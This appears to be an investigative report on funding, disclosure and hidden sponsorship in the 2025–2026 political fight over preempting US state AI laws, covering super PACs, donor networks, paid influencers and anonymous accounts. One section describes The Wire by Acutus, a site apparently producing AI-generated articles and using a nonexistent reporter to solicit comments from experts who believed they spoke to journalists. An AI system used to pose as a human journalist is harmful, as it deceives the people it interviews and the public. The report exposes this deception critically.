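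Leading the Future's totals are higher than those in the public record. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported just over $75 million in June 2026. An announced total can include pledges and money for affiliated nonprofits, which a super PAC's filings would not show.

One such nonprofit is Build American AI, which ran the $10 million campaign of November 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* had reported in October that the group would not have to disclose its donors. In November, the public could find out which network the group belonged to, but not who all its donors were. By August 2026 it had about $50 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

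Building America's Future, a pro-Trump nonprofit, joined the campaign for preemption while Congress was debating the defence bill. In a television advertisement, it blamed "liberal states" for America losing an AI race with China and asked Congress for "one national rulebook". Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* put the cost at six figures and named Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, among the group's funders. The advertisement named California's governor, and viewers who did not know about Musk's funding would have taken it for a partisan message about the governor. It is a better example of a hidden interest than Build American AI's campaign, which was much larger.

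In July 2026 Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he noted that the group supports New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. But the group had spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped lead the bill through the legislature, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. It came to support the bill after Governor Kathy Hochul had the penalties and reporting duties weakened to bring it closer to California's law.

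Vlasto's denial is accurate but limited. A company that wants uniform rules can accept two large states with similar requirements and still prefer that Congress override both. CNBC described that override as the aim of the November campaign.

### The charge against the opponents' donors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on 14 October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

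A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company had opposed the moratorium but preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about motive, because a law can spare small companies and still suit a large one that already does what it requires. Whatever its motive, Anthropic lobbied under its own name, so the charge against it is self-interest rather than astroturfing.

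Sacks's second accusation was closer to a charge of astroturfing. In November he argued that public distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried among these donors. Weiss-Blatt concluded that this was a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

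Open Philanthropy is Moskovitz's foundation and, according to her, by far the largest funder. It replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors stress.

Adelstein's point is a serious problem for Sacks, because if a billion dollars had manufactured public opinion, the public should be repeating the message the money paid for. The billion is also a total for work on AI risk, including university laboratories and blogs, rather than for opposition to preemption. Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to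 measure the effect of American philanthropy.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that favours preemption, later published a larger total. *The $43 Billion Machine* counts $5.9 billion already spent by effective-altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic, and $37.8 billion that they have pledged. The group's press release described the money already spent as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes", but the report puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The largest item is $3.9 billion in grants by Moskovitz's foundation, which also funds work such as global health.

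Claypool made a similar mistake in *Robo-Trump*, a Public Citizen article opposing preemption. He put the technology industry's "influence spending" at more than $1.1 billion by adding up the industry's lobbying on all subjects, its gifts to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom, and its executives' and investors' political donations since the 2024 election cycle. Musk alone gave nearly half of the political donations. Moskovitz and the investor Reid Hoffman appear in both totals, as part of Big Tech's influence in Claypool's and as part of the network against Trump's AI policy in the Bull Moose Project's. Since both sides can count the same donor as an opponent, a donor's total giving is little evidence of his position on preemption.

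### What the grant records confirm

The narrower claim that these donors fund groups opposed to preemption is true. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, records a grant of $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) for general support. ARI lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and several individuals as supporters on its website, and says it operates independently of its donors.

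Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, drew attention in early 2026 over its work in Utah. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* found two grants in Encode's 2024 tax documents, $125,000 from an arm of the Omidyar Network and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The article missed a larger grant, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), of $250,000 in general support from that institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Encode's *Donate* page names both the institute and Heising-Simons, and states that the group takes no money from corporations or from executives at leading AI companies.

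Encode gave $10,000 on 14 January 2026 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. Soon after, he introduced HB 286, a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House told Utah in a letter of 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Encode had paid for a poll that found broad support for the bill, and then cited the poll in mass text messages that accused "an unelected White House bureaucrat" of thwarting Utahns and urged recipients to press their representatives.

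The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, helped commission the poll. The group does not disclose its donors, and its chief executive spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Its policy director told the Washington Examiner that 91 percent of both Republicans and Democrats supported the bill. A separate poll for the Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank, also found broad support for AI regulation, although voters gave parents, technology companies and schools more responsibility than government for keeping children safe. The Sutherland poll makes the direction of Encode's result believable, but not the 91 percent figure.

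The Utah campaign was paid mobilisation, and nothing in the Examiner's account suggests that Encode invented or paid the people who responded. The article does not state whether the texts identified their sender, so it is unclear whether Encode hid its role. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, described the group as nonpartisan and noted that it had worked with Ted Cruz on a federal law against sexual deepfakes.

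Encode's Tennessee campaign looks worse. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project, based in Washington and San Francisco, run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The name suggests a group of local citizens, much as "American Edge Project" suggests a patriotic group. Both Encode campaigns took place in 2026 and promoted state bills, so neither is evidence about who opposed the moratorium.

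### Anthropic's donations in 2026

Anthropic's large political gifts also came later. In February 2026 the company announced $20 million for Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). A second announcement in July brought the total to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). The company barred the group from using either gift to influence elections, but a large restricted gift can free other money for the group's affiliated super PACs. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

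Brad Carson leads both ARI and the newer Public First Action, which does not publish its donors, although Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google and X. He was still open to preemption if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules, a position similar to Vlasto's.

### Testing the step from "funded" to "fake"

ARI's petitions and Build American AI's calls to Congress were both funded, so a test based on funding alone would label both fake. A more useful test is how easily the public could find the funders.

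| Organisation | Position on preemption | What the public can learn about its funders | Start of the activity described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Against | Its website names its main donors | Spring 2025 |
| Leading the Future | For | Federal filings name its donors | August 2025 |
| Build American AI | For | Its link to Leading the Future is public; other donors are not | October 2025 |
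| Building America's Future | For | Press reports name Musk; other donors are unknown | Late 2025 |
| Encode | Against | Its website names several foundations | January 2026 |
| Public First Action | Against | Anthropic disclosed its own gifts; other donors are unknown | Late 2025 |

Neither side is consistently more open about its funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for concealing its donors when its chief rival's super PAC names them. It acknowledged that Build American AI probably also has undisclosed donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reported that the super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did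 not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Whether donors can explain the Republican opposition

The claim that effective-altruist donors manufactured the opposition is weakest when applied to Republican officials. By the Bull Moose Project's own count, 99.8 percent of the donor network's political giving went to Democrats. No published charge identifies a payment from these donors to any of the 17 Republican governors who wrote to Congress in June 2025, or to any Republican attorney general who signed a letter.

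Those officials also had their own states' laws and powers to defend. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the moratorium would limit states' ability to protect their citizens from AI's risks. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the later attempt "a subsidy to Big Tech".

The order of events also counts against the theory. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) named Marsha Blackburn as a candidate Public First Action was supporting, and in July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* listed Josh Hawley among the beneficiaries of a new campaign. In June 2025, before Public First Action existed, both senators had promised to strip out the moratorium, so the group was rewarding a position they already held.

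Claypool calculated that 74 percent of the technology donors' political spending favoured Republicans, yet Republican senators and governors kept the moratorium from getting the votes it needed. Those donors may well have helped get the provision into the bill, but they could not prevent its removal.

Money more plausibly explains how the letter was organised, since advocacy groups with paid staff could circulate it in 50 states far more easily than the legislators who signed it could.

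## Investigations of hidden sponsorship: influencers, a news site and anonymous accounts

Reporters and watchdogs can't tell from donation and lobbying records whether a group paid people to pass off its message as their own opinion. They have to rely on other evidence, such as a leaked offer, a tracking link or a website's code. They published four such investigations in 2026, mostly about the AI industry and its political allies.

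Three of the four came wholly or partly from the Midas Project, a nonprofit advocacy group that publishes Model Republic and criticizes OpenAI. Its director, Tyler Johnston, has discussed OpenAI's subpoena of the group on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The group states on its fundraising page that it takes no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and no money from their leaders, but this statement does not name its actual donors. A reader commenting on one of Johnston's articles wrote that such work would be better if the author disclosed the source of the funding.

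### The $5,000 influencer offers

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, discovered one campaign when she was offered money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She wrote about the offer in Wired in May 2026, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. Marketing agencies were proposing deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her the aim was to make Americans see China's progress in AI as a threat to their safety. The client was Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future.

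IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes preemption, calls the resulting TikTok and Instagram posts undisclosed advertisements. According to the release, the agencies sought "left-of-center" influencers. These influencers' followers would probably have been more sceptical of the same message from a super PAC funded by technology investors.

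The link between the offers and Build American AI is well documented, because an employee of the agency described the campaign. The link to OpenAI is disputed. The company told Wired that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". OpenAI says that its president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC but told Wired he was no longer involved in its daily decisions.

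In June, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to Obsolete. OpenAI again denied being a funder. Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have been loosely referring to money from Brockman, OpenAI's president. The evidence supports the claim that Brockman helped fund the network, but not that the company did.

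Supporters of preemption had also warned about China in 2025, so the videos may have helped their cause indirectly. But a viewer who came away worried about Chinese AI might just as easily have wanted tighter export controls or stricter federal rules.

### Urban Legend's tracking links

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had promoted articles about AI, probably for money. The article's author, Philip Dowdell, traced the posts to Urban Legend, a conservative influencer marketing firm, by following their links:

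1. An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. The link sends the reader's browser to a tracking site, at an address containing a code for that influencer and that campaign.
3. The tracking site forwards the reader to the article almost instantly, so few people would notice the detour.
4. Dowdell collected posts whose links passed through this site and counted each destination as a separate campaign.

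He found more than 8,000 such posts. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did.

Two clues connect the tracking site to Urban Legend. In 2022 Wired identified another domain that the firm used for its campaigns, and links from that domain passed through the tracking site as early as 2021. Many of the destination addresses also contained a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the traffic, and none named another source without also naming Urban Legend.

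The evidence of payment is nearly as good. In terms found in an archived copy of its software from December 2023, the firm promised influencers fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm. Dowdell did not show a payment for each post, but it is hard to see why so many people would otherwise use links with personal tracking codes.

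It is much less clear who hired Urban Legend. The most common themes in the posts were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's policy on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Nvidia stood to gain from some of these posts, but that doesn't prove it paid for them. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to David Sacks.

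Some of the articles were probably advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising Nvidia's chip sales to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the publishers did not respond.

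The campaigns look more like the work of a firm with many clients than like a single industry effort. Some attacked OpenAI, whose president helps fund the network that includes Build American AI, and three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

Tracking codes are better evidence than similar wording, because someone who innocently copied another influencer's link would also copy that influencer's code. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* had relied on similar wording ten months earlier. It examined about a dozen conservative influencers who began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, in mid-January 2026. Two of them had typed "AI" with a lower-case L in place of the capital I, which suggests that they copied from the same text. Several also appeared to have ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays influencers to post.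 But political allies also share talking points for free, and Model Republic acknowledged that the influencers might not have been paid.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received an email from a "Michael Chen" requesting comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only written questions and gave the article's full title in advance. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no such reporter. Chen had also written to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February request about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

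Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It flagged 69 percent as fully AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's publicly visible code also suggested the use of AI. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

The site also exposed its editing records. The automated review of a typical article took 44 seconds from first correction to last, and the article went online ten seconds later. The site published 42 articles that its own software had marked as needing revision. At least one expert, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, gave comments believing he was talking to "independent journalists".

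Johnston's evidence about who ran the site is weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site quoted Hynes as an outside source and published stories that suited Novus's clients, including the drug makers' trade group. Novus also listed Targeted Victory as a client. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* had already examined Targeted Victory, whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

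These connections are real, but none is direct evidence that Novus ran the site or that Leading the Future paid for an article. Only about 15 percent of the articles covered AI, so Novus could have built the site mainly for other clients. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be using" Acutus, and Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial". *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, from Tom's Hardware, repeated Johnston's account of the ownership trail and credited him, so it isn't independent confirmation.

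The super PAC Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had dismissed the vendor, according to Obsolete. This strengthened the case, because the super PAC conceded that someone working for it had probably used the site, but it is still unproven whether the super PAC knew at the time. The same is true of the broadband companies whose contractors faked comments in 2017.

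Few people seem to have read the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found in August that the site had attracted almost no traffic and had published nothing since Johnston's article. The site probably deceived the people it interviewed more thoroughly than it did the public. Its articles came close to the subject of preemption by criticising both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI.

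### The anonymous accounts

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear an AI catastrophe, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Obsolete quotes their finding that John Doomer had posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman. The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the air systems in their data centres.

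Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes a wider network, including memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule the industry's critics. Its headline says Leading the Future paid for the accounts, but the text says only that they were tied to "people connected to" the super PAC. It adds that hardly anyone shared the material except Leading the Future's affiliates, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon.

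Sharing a post doesn't show who wrote or paid for it. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project explains how Lorenz and Johnston identified the people behind the accounts, and the link depends on that identification. Johnston also had a personal stake, since he says the same network has targeted him.

OpenAI responded in general terms in a June post on political advocacy, saying it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether Build American AI was involved.

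If the connection is real, the John Doomer account is the most serious deception in any of these investigations. An influencer who hides a payment may still believe the message, but this account attributed violent ideas to people who had not expressed them. Its purpose was presumably to discredit the industry's opponents rather than to invent support for the industry, so it would not quite be astroturfing.

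### Hidden messaging by opponents of preemption

Investigators exposed more cases on the industry's side partly because of where they looked. The Midas Project exists to monitor AI companies, and its lead on Acutus came from Encode, which opposes preemption. A watchdog sympathetic to the industry might have found other things.

Some charges against opponents of preemption raise similar questions, including those about Encode's role in Tennesseans for AI Safety and Urban Legend's campaigns for the three cautionary articles. Someone probably paid for those campaigns too, but the tracking links do not show whether the client opposed preemption.

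The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accused a group called Humans First of only pretending to be conservative. It reported, citing NBC News, that key figures in the group came from left-wing activism. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party movement, had compared the fight over AI data centres to that movement's revolt against political elites.

That would be misleading if Humans First claimed to speak only for conservatives. But the accusation is about the organisers' politics rather than a hidden sponsor, and Kremer was talking about data centres, not states' power to pass AI laws.

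### Whether anyone hid a sponsor during the 2025 decisions

The four investigations score very differently on the four-question test:

| Investigation | Was the sponsor hidden? | Were supporters invented, paid or misled? | Was it about preemption? | Was it during the 2025 fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's influencer offers | Yes, if the posts were undisclosed | Paid | No, about China | Not shown; reported in May 2026 |
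| Urban Legend | Yes, in most posts | Probably paid | Mostly chips and "woke" AI | Possibly, in its last weeks |
| The Wire by Acutus | Yes | A reporter invented, interviewees misled | Partly, through criticism of state regulation | No, launched on 29 December 2025 |
| Anonymous accounts | Yes, if the link holds | A false opponent invented | No, about the industry's critics | Not shown; reported in June 2026 |

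None of these investigations shows that anyone secretly paid for messages about the moratorium before the Senate voted, or about the December 2025 order before Trump signed it. Acutus was the closest in subject, but it opened 18 days after the signing.

Urban Legend is the least clear case. Its AI campaigns had been running for more than a year by mid-November 2026, so the earliest probably overlapped with the fight over the defence bill and the drafting of the order. Dowdell's summary of their themes mentions neither the order nor the moratorium, but it includes a group of articles with other arguments against regulation, some of which could have concerned state laws.

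The television advertisement by Building America's Future, a group that Elon Musk helped fund, is a better candidate from the period itself. But it ran under the group's own name and the press reported Musk's support, so this was incomplete disclosure rather than a fake citizens' movement.

The lack of proof for the summer of 2025 is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because firms were already selling this service. In March 2025, two months before the House vote, a journalist revealed that Influenceable was paying conservative influencers $1,000 or more per post to attack a plan to stop people buying soda with food stamps, as Model Republic recounts. A similar campaign for or against the moratorium could have escaped notice, since several known cases were discovered because someone was careless, for example by sending an offer to a reporter who covers paid influencers or leaving editing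 software visible on a public website.

Ordinary advertisements are easier to trace. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used Google's public archive of political advertising to examine more than 300 online video campaigns in the 2026 elections. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Private payments to influencers don't appear in such an archive. New York's attorney general could obtain internal documents when investigating the net-neutrality comments, but reporters and watchdogs have no power to demand such documents.
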